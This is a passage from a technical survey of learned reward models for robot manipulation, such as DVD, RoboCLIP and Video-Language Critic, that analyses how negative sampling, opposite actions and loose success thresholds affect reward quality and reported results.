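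The score is a probability only for pairs drawn as they were in training, where half of them match. Suppose a robot tries random motions, 3 in 100 of them close the drawer, and the failures resemble the non-matching clips from training. A score of 0.8 then multiplies the odds of success by four, from 3:97 to 12:97, which is a probability of about 11%. The ranking of the motions doesn't change, but anyone who stopped the robot at the first score above 0.8 would usually stop it too early.

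### The non-matching clips shape the reward

The reward depends on how the different-task clips are chosen, because n appears in the formula. Suppose the anchor shows closing, and the robot clip shows a gripper that moves up to the front of a drawer and stops. Suppose also that 20% of closing clips and 10% of opening clips look like this, and that no clips of any other task do.

If every different-task clip showed opening, the ideal score would be 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67. If the different-task clips came equally from 14 other tasks, including opening, n would be 0.10/14, or about 0.007, and the score would be 0.97 for the same robot behavior. Easy non-matches raise the scores of ambiguous clips because the network is rarely trained to distinguish those clips from similar ones.

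The choice of non-matches can also change how robot clips rank, and therefore which motion a planner chooses. Another kind of robot clip might resemble 20% of closing clips, 5% of pushing clips and no opening clips. If all the non-matches show opening, this clip scores 1.0 and the gripper that stops at the drawer scores 0.67. If they all show pushing, this clip scores 0.8 and the gripper scores 1.0.

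With a class score, the labels compete for probability each time the classifier runs, but in DVD they compete only during training. If a robot puts something next to a bottle instead of behind it, this competition lowers its score only if the non-matches in training included clips of "putting next to". Something-Something has no label for a failed attempt at the right task, so human clips of other tasks do little to teach DVD that a gripper hovering at an open drawer has failed.

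Nair and colleagues provide direct evidence that non-matches matter on a real robot. Their model scores a pair of images, one from the start of an attempt and one from later, against a written instruction. Some of their non-matches pair the images with an instruction for a different task. Others keep the correct instruction but swap the two images, so that a drawer that went from closed to open appears to go from open to closed. They then trained the model again without the swapped examples:

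| Instruction (10 trials each) | With swapped examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

There were only ten trials per task, but the difference in the totals, 33 successes out of 50 against 18, is unlikely to be due to chance. The losses also fall where one would expect. Moving a drawer or a stapler changes a particular object, and a model that never had to learn the direction of the change could give a high score to any image that contains the object. For the two reaching tasks, it is mostly enough to recognise a gripper next to the right thing. DVD takes whole clips, so it can use the order of events, but its training too pushes it to do so only if some of the non-matching clips look similar apart from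 the order, as clips of opening do for closing.

### Robot clips and tasks that only people performed

Chen and colleagues explain in their appendix that, when they sample triplets, the clips that accompany an anchor can come from people or from the robot. For some tasks they have only human clips. The sampling rule seems to have a side effect on those tasks, although this is an inference from the rule and not their finding.

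Suppose the anchor shows a person opening something, and DVD has no robot clips of opening. The same-task clip must then be human, but the different-task clip may show a robot closing a drawer. Whenever a training pair combines a clip of opening with a robot clip, in either order, the correct answer is "different". The network can therefore reduce its loss by learning a shortcut, which is to output a low score whenever one clip shows opening and the other contains a robot arm.

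Suppose half of the different-task clips are robot clips, and a network detects only the anchor's task and whether the other clip shows a robot. When the anchor shows opening, human clips make up all of the matches and half of the non-matches, so the ideal score for a human clip is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. None of the matches are robot clips, so their ideal score is 0. For closing, which has robot clips, the shortcut doesn't help if robots also make up half of the matches. Every clip then scores 0.5, and the network has to compare the actions to do better.

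The penalty would fall on exactly the tasks for which human video is supposed to replace robot video, but it may not be total. In training, the robot clips paired with an anchor clip of opening a drawer all show other tasks. A robot opening a drawer never appears, so m and n are both zero for that pair and the formula is undefined. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks warns that a discriminator's behaviour is undefined at points that training never visits. In practice, the network has to generalize from two conflicting kinds of example: human clips of opening, which raise the score, and robot clips of other tasks, which lower it.

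A planner may still choose well, because it compares robot clips only with one another. Suppose three motions would have logits of 2, 0.5 and −1 without the penalty, giving scores of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. (The logit of a score s is log(s/(1−s)).) If the arm's presence lowers each logit by 4, the scores become 0.12, 0.03 and 0.007. All are low, but their order is the same, so the planner picks the same motion. This may partly explain why DVD can work on tasks without robot clips, where Chen and colleagues report that human video raised the success rate.

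The order stays the same only if the penalty is about equal for every candidate. If the third motion keeps the arm mostly out of view and loses just 0.5, its logit is −1.5 and its score is 0.18, the highest of the three. The robot would then choose the motion that hides its arm. The penalty also matters whenever the robot uses the score itself rather than the order. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward could help a robot know when to ask for help, but a robot whose scores never rise above 0.12 would ask constantly.

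A simple fix would be to use only human clips as non-matches for anchors whose task has no robot clips. The network would then never train on such an anchor paired with a robot clip, so it would not learn the shortcut from those pairs, though its scores for them would still be extrapolations.

### Planning with predicted video

Chen and colleagues used DVD for visual planning. The planner samples 100 action sequences, and DVD scores the predicted video of each against the human clip. The robot executes one of the five highest-scoring sequences, chosen at random.

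The video model, from *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017), conditions its predictions on the robot's actions. The same push can make a mug slide or tip over, and a model that always predicts one outcome tends to produce a blurred average of the two. This model also takes a random input, drawn once per video or once per frame, so different draws can produce different sharp outcomes. DVD learned from camera footage and simulator images, so a blurred drawer in a prediction could lower the score of a good motion or raise the score of a bad one.

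The example planning command in the code uses no rounds of the cross-entropy method, so the planner samples once and ranks the results. On the real robot, Chen and colleagues ran two rounds. Both are small searches, and a planner that evaluates 100 candidates has little chance of finding a rare motion that DVD badly overrates. A policy trained for 100,000 episodes, as in Concept2Robot, has far more chances to find one, so good planning results do not guarantee that the same reward would work in reinforcement learning.

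Choosing at random among the five best sequences also limits the success rate. Suppose only 3 of the 100 sequences would close the drawer. With a perfect reward and a perfect video model, those three would rank at the top, and the robot would succeed 60% of the time. Picking at random from all 100 would succeed 3% of the time. A 60% success rate could therefore come from a perfect reward when good motions are rare or a mediocre one when they are common. Comparing two rewards in the same scene with the same sampler is safer than interpreting either success rate alone.

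### The cost of a new scene

DVD can score attempts in a new scene without any clips from it, but the planner needs data from that scene. Chen and colleagues trained the planner's video model in each scene where they tested the robot, using 10,000 episodes of random actions in each of four simulated scenes. Collecting the data on the real robot took about 75 hours.

The claim that DVD generalizes to new scenes therefore applies only to the reward, not the whole robot. Someone who moved the arm to a different kitchen could keep DVD as it is, but would have to let the arm make random motions there for days before it could plan. Those motions also have to include useful contact, because if the arm never bumps the drawer, the video model has no examples of a drawer moving and is unlikely to predict one closing.

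The 75 hours look more reasonable when the robot has many tasks in one place, since the same video model serves all of them. Over 20 tasks, that is less than four hours each. In simulation, 10,000 episodes per scene is also fewer than the 100,000 per task that Shao and colleagues usually ran. DVD doesn't require a planner. Its score could replace the class score in Concept2Robot's training loop. This would avoid the video model but require new trial and error for every task.

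A more recent approach uses the human clip without a reward. The model in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) takes the current image, the robot's state, and a reference video with its actions, and predicts both the robot's actions and the video that should follow. It doesn't search over candidates, so it needs no reward to rank them. Its criteria for training pairs are stricter than DVD's, because the two clips must show similar motion as well as the same task. The paths in the selected pairs are more similar in shape than those in random same-task pairs, by 0.36 in cosine similarity (which runs from −1 to 1).

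On 137 held-out episodes, replacing the reference with a similar motion from a different source affected the predicted actions less than replacing it with a different task from the same source. A same-task discriminator also needs this property, because its score should depend on the task and not on who or what performs it. However, the newer method has to recover the person's actions from their body movement, whereas DVD needs only the clips and their labels.

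## Rewarding a robot for matching a written instruction

DVD needs a human clip for every task, and its training relies on the labels of Something-Something to decide which clips match. A model trained on captioned video can use a sentence instead of a human clip. It turns the robot's video into one list of numbers and the sentence into another, and the similarity of the two lists is the reward. The model accepts any sentence, so an engineer can define a new task by typing one.

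### Clips and sentences as vectors

A video encoder turns the robot's clip into a vector $z_v$ (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns the task description into a vector $z_d$. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product $z_d \cdot z_v$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

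Suppose the vectors had only two entries, one that is large when a drawer is involved and one that is positive for closing and negative for opening. Let "closing a drawer" have the vector (0.9, 0.3). These invented clips would then earn the following rewards:

| Robot clip | Vector | Reward for "closing a drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the drawer | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.87 |
| Opens the drawer | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.75 |
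| Waits beside a mug | (0.1, 0) | 0.09 |

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, none with such a clear meaning. But the example shows a real risk. Most of the reward comes from the drawer, so a robot that does the opposite of the instruction still gets 86% of the reward for obeying.

Unlike a class score, the dot product does not fall when a competing label scores higher. An engineer can add competition by also computing the similarity to a few alternative sentences and applying a softmax, but this helps only if the encoders already distinguish between the sentences.

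### What contrastive training teaches

The encoders learn from pairs of clips and captions. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, give the standard contrastive loss for a batch of N clips $v_i$ with captions $c_i$:

$$L_{v\to c} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{S(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S(v_i,c_j)}}$$

Here S is the score the model gives to a clip and a caption. The fraction is a softmax over all the captions in the batch, so those captions serve as a list of labels that changes with every batch. The full loss averages this expression with a second one that swaps the roles of clips and captions, so the model must also match each caption to its own clip.

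As with DVD's non-matching clips, how much the model learns about motion depends on which captions share a batch. If a clip of someone closing a drawer scores 3 with its own caption, 1 with "pouring water" and 0 with "whisking eggs", the correct caption gets a probability of 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. The model could achieve this by recognising the drawer and ignoring what the hand does with it. If "opening a drawer" replaces "pouring water" and scores 2.8, the probability drops to 0.54 and the loss rises to 0.63. The model can then reduce the loss only by learning the difference between opening and closing. Captions this close to the correct one, known as hard negatives, seldom land in the same batch by chance when the clips cover all of everyday life.

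### RoboCLIP

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a model of this kind as a reward without training it on any robot data. The model was S3D, not CLIP as the paper's title suggests. Other researchers had trained S3D, a video network, on HowTo100M, a collection of short narrated clips of people doing everyday things. The clips vary in camera angle, actor, lighting and background, and Sontakke and colleagues hoped this variety had made S3D's vectors independent of who performs an action, even when it is a robot.

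An episode lasts 128 steps. The program keeps about every fourth frame to get the 32 frames that S3D takes as input, crops them to 250 by 250 pixels and computes $z_v$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the unscaled $z_d \cdot z_v$. As in Concept2Robot, the whole attempt gets a single score. But a RoboCLIP policy chooses an action at every step, so the learning algorithm (PPO, a common one) has to determine which of the 128 actions contributed to the reward.

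S3D's video encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, so the task description can be a sentence or a video. Sontakke and colleagues tried both, always in simulation:

| Task description | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| A sentence | Meta-World: close a drawer, close a door, press a button |
| One video of a robot doing the task in the same scene | Franka Kitchen: move a kettle, open a hinged cabinet, open a sliding cabinet |
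| One video of a person or an animated hand | Meta-World: press a button, open a drawer, open a door |

Only one of the last three videos, of somebody opening a fridge, showed a real person, and the other two were stock animations. The kitchen experiments used a robot video instead of a sentence because S3D's vectors matched text poorly with the look of that simulator. A sentence is the most convenient way to use the method, but the evidence that it works therefore comes only from Meta-World.

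The wording also seems to matter. The sentence for the door task was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks more like a box than a door. Without a success measure to check against, a user would not know which wording to choose.

In the kitchen, the video used to describe the hinged-cabinet task included a flourish of the wrist, and the trained policy unexpectedly copied it. The robot missed the handle, kept twirling and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. S3D's vectors evidently hold information about how a movement is performed, which is useful to a robot only if the task requires moving that way.

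### The two- to threefold gain

Sontakke and colleagues compared RoboCLIP mainly with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward by training a network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's. They report two to three times the "zero-shot" performance of these baselines, meaning performance after the robot has practised with the RoboCLIP reward but before it has received any of the true task reward. They say that at this point the robot could already complete the three tasks that had a written instruction.

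The baselines had an advantage because they received the exact positions of objects, while RoboCLIP's reward used only pixels. (The RoboCLIP policies did observe exact positions when choosing actions.) But the baselines were also at a disadvantage, because GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations and each got only one. A twofold or threefold gain over them is therefore a much weaker result than the same gain over a hand-written reward.

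The graphs also show the simulator's reward per episode, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so twice the reward does not mean twice the success rate. In the kitchen, the plotted rewards are zero or negative, so ratios between them mean little.

In the Meta-World experiments with text and with human or animated video, Sontakke and colleagues trained the robot's policy on the RoboCLIP reward and then fine-tuned it on the true task reward. On two harder tasks, pushing a coffee mug and opening a faucet, the RoboCLIP reward taught the arm to reach the right object but not to complete the task. The researchers then fine-tuned those policies on a single robot demonstration, including its actions, and the reward rose by about 200%. The finished policies for these two tasks therefore depend on robot data, even though the reward model never trained on any.

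Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to choose a policy, training for a fixed number of steps and keeping the version that scored highest. They acknowledge that this would be impossible outside a simulator, where a person would have to watch the robot's progress. Singh and Liao's reruns of Concept2Robot have the same weakness.

In one ablation, they replaced S3D with CLIP, scored only the last image of each episode, and found no useful signal. This suggests that motion matters, but CLIP was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The result does agree with Mahdisoltani and colleagues' finding that single frames carry little information about actions.

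### Training on video of many robots

Video-Language Critic also uses a written instruction, but it learns from robot videos instead of human ones. Alakuijala and colleagues trained it on 698,000 captioned episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many robotics laboratories. Only 0.33% of those episodes show the arm used in Meta-World, where they tested it.

The model also scores the clip and the sentence together instead of comparing a separate vector for each. Its encoders start from CLIP and process each frame separately. A transformer then takes the frame features in order, along with the sentence features, and outputs a score. To test this choice, Alakuijala and colleagues made 19 sets of simulated clips. The clips in each set start from the same scene, but the arm reaches for different objects. The correct clip scored highest 80% of the time with the joint transformer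 and 60% with separate vectors.

To the contrastive loss they add a ranking term. For a successful clip with T frames it is

$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max\big(0,\;S(v_{1:t},c)-S(v_{1:t+1},c)\big)$$

where $v_{1:t}$ is the clip up to frame t and α sets the weight of the term. The term penalises every fall in the score as the clip goes on. If the scores run 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7, the penalty is 0.1α, for the one step down. A score that never changes has no penalty, so the term doesn't by itself force the score to rise. It needs the contrastive loss, which pushes up the score of the whole clip. With the ranking term, accuracy on the 19 sets rose from 80% to 88%, although Alakuijala and colleagues chose α on those same sets, which flatters the result a little.

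The practical benefit over RoboCLIP is a reward at every step that grows as the drawer closes.

#### How much faster the robot learned

In Meta-World, Alakuijala and colleagues compared their reward with a sparse reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Their reward added the learned score, with a weight of 1, to the sparse reward, with a weight of 50. The robot therefore still needs something that detects success, and the learned score guides it toward completion.

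With the model trained on Open X-Embodiment, the robot needed on average 2.1 times fewer practice steps than with the sparse reward alone, and six or seven times fewer on a few tasks. This average covers only tasks that the robot solved under both rewards. Over all 25 tasks, success at a fixed amount of training rose from 58% to 63%, with a margin of four points on each figure, so the typical benefit is less certain than the 2.1-fold average suggests. Success reached 78% when the model was trained instead on a far smaller set of videos from Meta-World itself, with 2,000 successes and 1,600 failures.

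To compare their reward with earlier ones, the researchers trained every model on videos of 40 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. The earlier methods included the two-image binary objective of Nair and colleagues, RoboCLIP, this time fine-tuned on the robot videos, and three models built on still images (LIV, Voltron and R3M). The researchers again added each learned score to the sparse reward.

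| Learned score added to the sparse reward | Success on unseen tasks, % |
|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 72 ± 11 |
| Binary classification of two images | 59 ± 9 |
| RoboCLIP, fine-tuned | 50 ± 12 |
| LIV | 39 ± 11 |
| Voltron | 29 ± 9 |
| R3M | 16 ± 10 |
| None | 41 ± 8 |

None of the still-image models did better than using no learned score, and R3M clearly did worse. The lead over binary classification is less certain, because the error margins overlap and there were only six tasks. The measurements come from the point in training when Meta-World's hand-written reward reaches 98% success, so every learned reward here is still well behind a good hand-written one.

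Alakuijala and colleagues also had the models choose the one successful attempt out of six. Video-Language Critic chose correctly 80% of the time, RoboCLIP 46% and binary classification 36%. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

### New combinations of action and object

The main advantage of a written instruction is that it can combine an action and an object that never appeared together in training. For example, "Drop the box onto the book" names the objects that a class label leaves blank. Yang and colleagues attributed some of the class score's failures to those blanks.

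The success on six unseen tasks is the best evidence that models can use such sentences, though those tasks may not have been very different from the training tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues held out every fifth task in alphabetical order, which usually leaves tasks with similar names, and often similar motions, in the training set.

Sontakke and colleagues tried something bolder with the vectors themselves. They took the vector of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the vector of the word for the button and added that of the word for the drawer:

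$$z = z_{\text{video}}(\text{push button}) - z_{\text{text}}(\text{button}) + z_{\text{text}}(\text{drawer})$$

A policy trained to push a drawer shut with z as the task description scored higher than one trained from the sentence alone. This suggests that action and object are partly separable in S3D's vectors, although the comparison covers only one task, and pushing a button and pushing a drawer are nearly the same motion.

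Classifiers do not always recognise an action's verb independently of its object. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026) examines models designed to recognise the two separately so that they can name pairs that were not in their training data. A leading model labelled unseen clips of closing a drawer as "opening drawer", and this mistake made up 36% of the errors in that analysis. "Opening" was the verb that most often accompanied "drawer" in training, and the model had apparently learned to infer the verb from the object, which defeats the purpose of recognising them separately.

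A reward model can also get the object wrong. Alakuijala and colleagues warn that a model can match many captions to videos just from which objects are present. Even reward models trained on robot video have trouble when two similar objects are in view. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, Robometer, barely distinguishes opening the requested drawer from opening the one above it.

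### Opposite actions

Many household tasks come in pairs that use the same objects and differ only in direction. Bagad and Zisserman call these chiral actions in *Chirality in Action* (2025). They collected examples from three datasets of human video, including 16 pairs from Something-Something, such as folding and unfolding. In a second paper, *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025), they tested models that compare a clip's vector with a sentence's. Given "opening a door", a model had to rank clips of doors opening above clips of doors closing. Random ranking would score 50 on their scale.

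On the Something-Something pairs, CLIP scored 52.0 and InternVideo2, a large video model, scored 52.5. Both were within two points of chance on pairs from the other two datasets. But InternVideo2 scored 35.7, where chance was 6.3, when the wrong clips showed unrelated actions, so it could pick out clips of doors but could hardly tell which way the doors moved.

Bagad and Zisserman did not test S3D, so RoboCLIP may be better or worse than these models. Sontakke and colleagues included opening and closing a green drawer in their own check, and the correct sentence tracked the true reward best in both cases. This result is encouraging, but they used only ten videos per task.

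A newer and stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, has the same problem. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) used it to compute vectors for 990 clips that also make sense when played backwards. The cosine similarity between a clip and its reversal averaged 0.95. When they searched for clips by description, the right one ranked first 89.5% of the time, but only 55.5% after they added the reversed copies. Finding the right scene just as often but choosing the direction at random would give a score of about 45%.

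For a reward function, the important quantity is how much reward the robot loses by doing the task backwards. Let $d_v$ be the difference between the vectors of a clip and its reversal, and $d_t$ the difference between the vectors of their two descriptions. The loss, summed over both descriptions, is $d_t\cdot d_v$, which equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Oyama and colleagues report average lengths of 0.67 for $d_t$ and 0.29 for $d_v$, and an average cosine of 0.089. The product is about 0.017, or roughly 0.009 per description, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A change in the arm's position could easily shift the score by more than that.

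Comparing the instruction with rival sentences doesn't fix such a reward. In the invented drawer example, "closing" scored 0.12 higher than "opening". If the softmax divides similarities by 0.05, the value Oyama and colleagues use in training, that gap gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.92, while a gap of 0.009 gives it only 0.54.

Rewarding wrong behaviour does more harm than missing an equal number of successes. In video game experiments, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that agents learned less when a similarity reward was given for wrong behaviour than when they had no reward for following instructions. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents got stuck repeating useless actions. A robot that gets nearly as much reward for opening a drawer as for closing it could have similar problems, though the paper did not test robots.

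### Teaching direction

A classifier whose labels include both directions of a motion can learn to tell them apart, as the pushing and pulling tasks in Concept2Robot suggest, but training on such labels isn't always enough. *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in Video-LLMs through Stacked Temporal Attention in Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that InternVideo2-Chat, a video model that answers in text, confused pulling left to right with pulling right to left, and often still did after fine-tuning on those labels. Adding layers that compare frames over time largely corrected the problem.

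The other remedy is to train on hard negatives. Bagad and Zisserman fine-tuned Tarsier2, a language model that also accepts video, on 20,000 sets of sentences, some of which contrast an action with its opposite. This step used no video and raised the score on the Something-Something pairs from 77.7 to 88.9. The gain depends on the starting model, since the same method raised the score of Qwen's embedding model only from 72.0 to 73.0. Oyama and colleagues instead trained that model to separate each clip's embedding from that of the same clip reversed, which raised the 55.5% to 63.2%.

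*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same trick more directly to robot rewards. It trained a reward model to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed in a clip, and made extra training clips by playing successful ones forwards to a random point and then backwards. If a clip reverses after the robot grasps a cup, the robot then appears to drop the cup, and the model learned to lower its score. The model needs to know the order of the frames to tell "pull" from "push", but if every frame is numbered, it can estimate progress from the numbers and ignore the images. *ReWiND* therefore marked only the first frame. In a test with only five demonstrations for each of 20 training tasks, its reward model matched videos to the right instructions more clearly than RoboCLIP or Video-Language Critic did on 17 unseen Meta-World tasks.

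The largest current models are much better at judging the direction of an action when they answer questions about a video instead of reducing it to a vector. *RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks the same multiple-choice question about a clip and its reversal, and counts the pair only if both answers are right. In results that include models from 2026, four proprietary systems got 90.6% to 94.4% of the pairs right, and the best open model got 66.8%. On questions that the first and last frames don't give away, the proprietary systems got only 55.6% to 64.5%. (Liu and colleagues used two of those systems to select these questions, which lowers those two systems' scores.) Nearly all of the drop came from the reversed clips, where accuracy was 61% to 68%, compared with 94% or more on the same clips played forwards. The models tend to answer that events went the way they usually do,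 but a robot that is still learning often does something else.

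## Measuring how many tasks the reward covers

A model that accepts any sentence will return a reward for "tearing paper in half", even if the robot has one arm and the simulator has no paper that tears. Task coverage is narrower, since it includes only the tasks on which the reward leads the robot to succeed. Four different counts can pass for it:

1. actions the model can name, because they have a label or because it accepts them as an instruction
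2. actions a one-armed robot can physically perform in the available scenes
3. actions the robot learns from the reward, according to a separate success measure
4. actions the robot learns even though nobody trained the reward on them

Concept2Robot's classifier recognizes 174 actions, and Shao and colleagues attempted 78 of them, or 45%. How many of these the robot learned depends on the success rate required, since tasks like "putting something behind something" succeeded only about half the time. The number of actions learned without training the reward on them is necessarily zero, because the classifier can only score actions it was trained to label.

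### Why most labels drop out

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the Concept2Robot tasks and kept 68. They dropped ten environments in which the robot couldn't execute the task or the action didn't fit the command. They explain that the other 96 labels need two arms or are hard to simulate. Since the 68 kept and the ten dropped add up to the original 78, Shao and colleagues probably used the ten faulty environments. If so, their count was slightly too high.

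The full list of labels, which Goyal and colleagues print, suggests more reasons for dropping one:

| Reason | Sample labels |
|---|---|
| Needs two hands | "Pulling two ends of something so that it gets stretched", "Twisting (wringing) something wet until water comes out" |
| Material is hard to simulate | "Tearing something into two pieces", "Bending something until it breaks" |
| Pretending | "Pretending to open something without actually opening it" |
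| Moves the camera | "Turning the camera left while filming something", "Approaching something with your camera" |
| Involves no action | "Showing something behind something" |

Some of these limits come from the laboratory setup, not the reward. A robot with a second arm could perform the two-handed actions, and a physical robot can tear paper. More than 20 labels begin with "Pretending". A robot could pretend to open a drawer, for example, but these labels are more useful as contrasts to the real actions than as tasks.

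The labels have to be sorted individually because group names can be misleading. Goyal and colleagues put "Moving something away from the camera" in a group called "Camera motions", although the object moves, not the camera. One of DVD's test tasks was pushing a cup away from the camera.

Most of the missing labels were never tried, so the 45% is not a success rate for the reward and doesn't show how well the classifier would have scored those labels.

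Chen and colleagues chose their 15 labels for DVD because they suit a single arm and cover diverse actions. Seven of the labels also fit the simulated table, but there was no more specific reason for choosing the other eight. Each of the 15 has between 853 and 3,170 training clips of human video, compared with an average of about 970 across all 174 labels. Qualcomm (2022) lists only 367 clips for "Poking a stack of something so the stack collapses" and 403 for "Pouring something onto something". Results on the 15 may not carry over to labels with so few clips.

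### DVD on tasks outside its training pairs

To test DVD on new tasks, Chen and colleagues trained the comparison network without any human or robot clips of those tasks. They trained it on robot clips of three other tasks (opening the drawer, moving something from right to left, and not moving any objects) and human clips of 3, 6, 9 or 12 actions. Given a human clip of each target task, a planner then used DVD as its reward for closing the drawer, turning the faucet to the right and pushing the cup away from the camera.

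Each figure below is a success rate in percent over three sets of 100 trials, all in the original training scene.

| Method | Close drawer | Turn faucet | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 45 | 1 | 15 |
| DVD, robot clips only | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| DVD, with 3 human tasks | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| DVD, with 6 human tasks | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
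| DVD, with 9 human tasks | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| DVD, with 12 human tasks | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

The averages suggest that adding human video helps up to nine tasks and then helps slightly less, but the effect varies by task. Closing the drawer works best without any human video, and success falls from 67% in the robot-only version to 32% in the version with 12 human tasks. Between the same two versions, success with the faucet rises from 1% to 49%.

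But the 67% is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the robot-only version cannot tell the tasks apart and sends the arm to the same part of the table by default, which would explain why it closes the drawer so often and almost never turns the faucet. When given a robot clip instead of a human one, the same version closed the drawer 29% of the time and averaged 27% across the tasks. The behavioural cloning policy, which copies recorded robot actions, had a similar fault. It ignored the human clip and repeated one trajectory, so it did well on one task and failed the other two.

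Random actions push the cup far enough in 32% of trials, so the robot-only version's 30% is no evidence that the reward helped. If a task counts as covered when the reward beats random actions by 20 percentage points, DVD covers one of the three tasks with robot clips only, one with 3 human tasks, two with 6, three with 9 and two with 12. If 10 points are enough, the versions with 9 and 12 human tasks both cover all three.

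We also can't safely conclude that 12 human tasks are worse than nine. Nearly all of the fall in the average comes from the drawer, where success drops by 26 points. With 300 trials behind each figure, that drop is far too large to be chance in the trials, but it could still be chance in training. Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2023) point out in *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* that Chen and colleagues measured the spread over evaluation runs, whereas their own figures cover four training runs and often vary by ten points or more. A second network trained on the same 12 tasks might do much better or worse on the drawer.

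Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four target tasks, adding pushing the cup from left to right. The success rates in percent are averages over the four:

| Reward | Robot clips only | With 3 human tasks | With 6 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 19 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 | 45 | 69 | 67 |

Random actions succeeded 15% of the time, and planning with Concept2Robot's class score succeeded 34% of the time, so an independent rerun also found a gain from human video. However, DVD needed nine human tasks to outperform this plain classifier. The classifier had trained on labels for all four target tasks, so its 34% measures success on tasks the reward was trained on, not new ones.

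DVD's success rates are lower than in the original paper, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues used a different video model, planned the whole motion at once from 300 samples, and always executed the best one. They also changed what counts as success.

### What counts as closing a drawer

In Chen and colleagues' simulator, the drawer starts open at 0.07 and counts as closed if it is below 0.05 in the last frame. If zero means shut, the drawer has to travel only 29% of the way, and most people would still call it open. The faucet has to turn by more than 0.01. The cup starts at least 0.1 from the coffee machine and has to end up less than 0.07 away, so a push of a little over 0.03 can be enough. Yang and colleagues required the cup to move at least 0.1, which by itself could lower the success rate for what sounds like the same task.

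Loose thresholds help explain why random actions succeed 20% of the time. They also mean that a reward that recognises a closed drawer and one that recognises any inward push could get the same success rate, because both lead the robot to push the drawer past 0.05. The 58% success rate for the version with nine human tasks is best read as the share of trials in which the drawer moved inwards by at least 0.02.

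The simulator records the drawer's final position in every trial, so a paper could report success rates at thresholds of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 from the same trials with almost no extra work. If the rate fell sharply at the stricter thresholds, the robot would be learning from the reward to push drawers without fully closing them.

Each measure also covers only one object. A robot that knocks over the cup on its way to the drawer still counts as successful if it closes the drawer. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested DVD only on tasks that require no fine manipulation.

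### How new were the new tasks?

Chen and colleagues describe the three target tasks as unseen, but DVD's frozen encoder had already learned from human clips of them. The contact differed from one training stage to the next:

| Training stage | Contact with the target tasks |
|---|---|
| Video encoder | Labelled human clips of all 174 actions, including the targets |
| Comparison network, human clips | None |
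| Comparison network, robot clips | None of the targets, but clips of the same drawer opening and of objects moving the opposite way |
| Video prediction model | Unlabelled random motions in the same scene |

The comparison network still had to match a human and a robot performing an action, though it had never compared clips of that action in training. This is a useful form of generalization, since anyone can download an encoder trained on Something-Something, but it is not evidence that DVD could reward an action absent from all of its training data.

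To test that stronger claim, one could retrain the encoder without the target labels and compare the two versions. Removing only "Closing something" would not be enough, because the clips for "Pretending to close something without actually closing it" show nearly the same hand movement. Removing all the opening and closing labels would be better, but even this can miss other labels with similar movements. Pulling something from left to right may look much like pushing it from left to right, and both labels are among Chen and colleagues' 15. Removing the three targets leaves 12, so the version with 12 human tasks must have trained on clips of pulling to the right before the robot had to turn the faucet that way. If those clips were already in the set of nine, they might help explain why success with the faucet jumps from 17% to 53% with nine tasks.

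The results of Yang and colleagues need the same qualification. Their model had also learned from Something-Something before they adapted it to robots. In their comparison of 68 tasks, the training data included human clips of every action in the dataset, so 56 of the tasks were new only in that they had no robot clips. Exposure to the labels does not guarantee success, though. DVD succeeded less often on new tasks when they gave it the image encoder from their own model, which had also learned from annotated Something-Something clips.

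### Matching a human clip to a library of robot motions

Chane-Sane and colleagues tried to do without labelled robot clips altogether. Their method, Video-conditioned Policy learning (ViP), chooses a motion that the robot has already recorded instead of planning a new one:

1. Take a video encoder trained on Something-Something and add a small network on top. Train this network so that human clips with the same label get similar vectors.
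2. Record the robot moving about. On the simulated table, the gripper passed through three randomly chosen points in each recording. Nobody labels the recordings.
3. Compute the vector of each recording and store it in a library. Train a policy to reproduce the robot's actions from the current image and the vector of the whole recording.
4. At test time, compute the vector of a human clip and find the recordings in the library with the most similar vectors. Average their vectors and run the policy on the average.

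The similarity in the last step acts as a reward, since the robot performs whatever scores highest against the human clip. On the simulated table, Chane-Sane and colleagues averaged the top 1% of recordings in the library. Using only the best match lowered the success rate, perhaps because the top recording's similarity score is sometimes too high.

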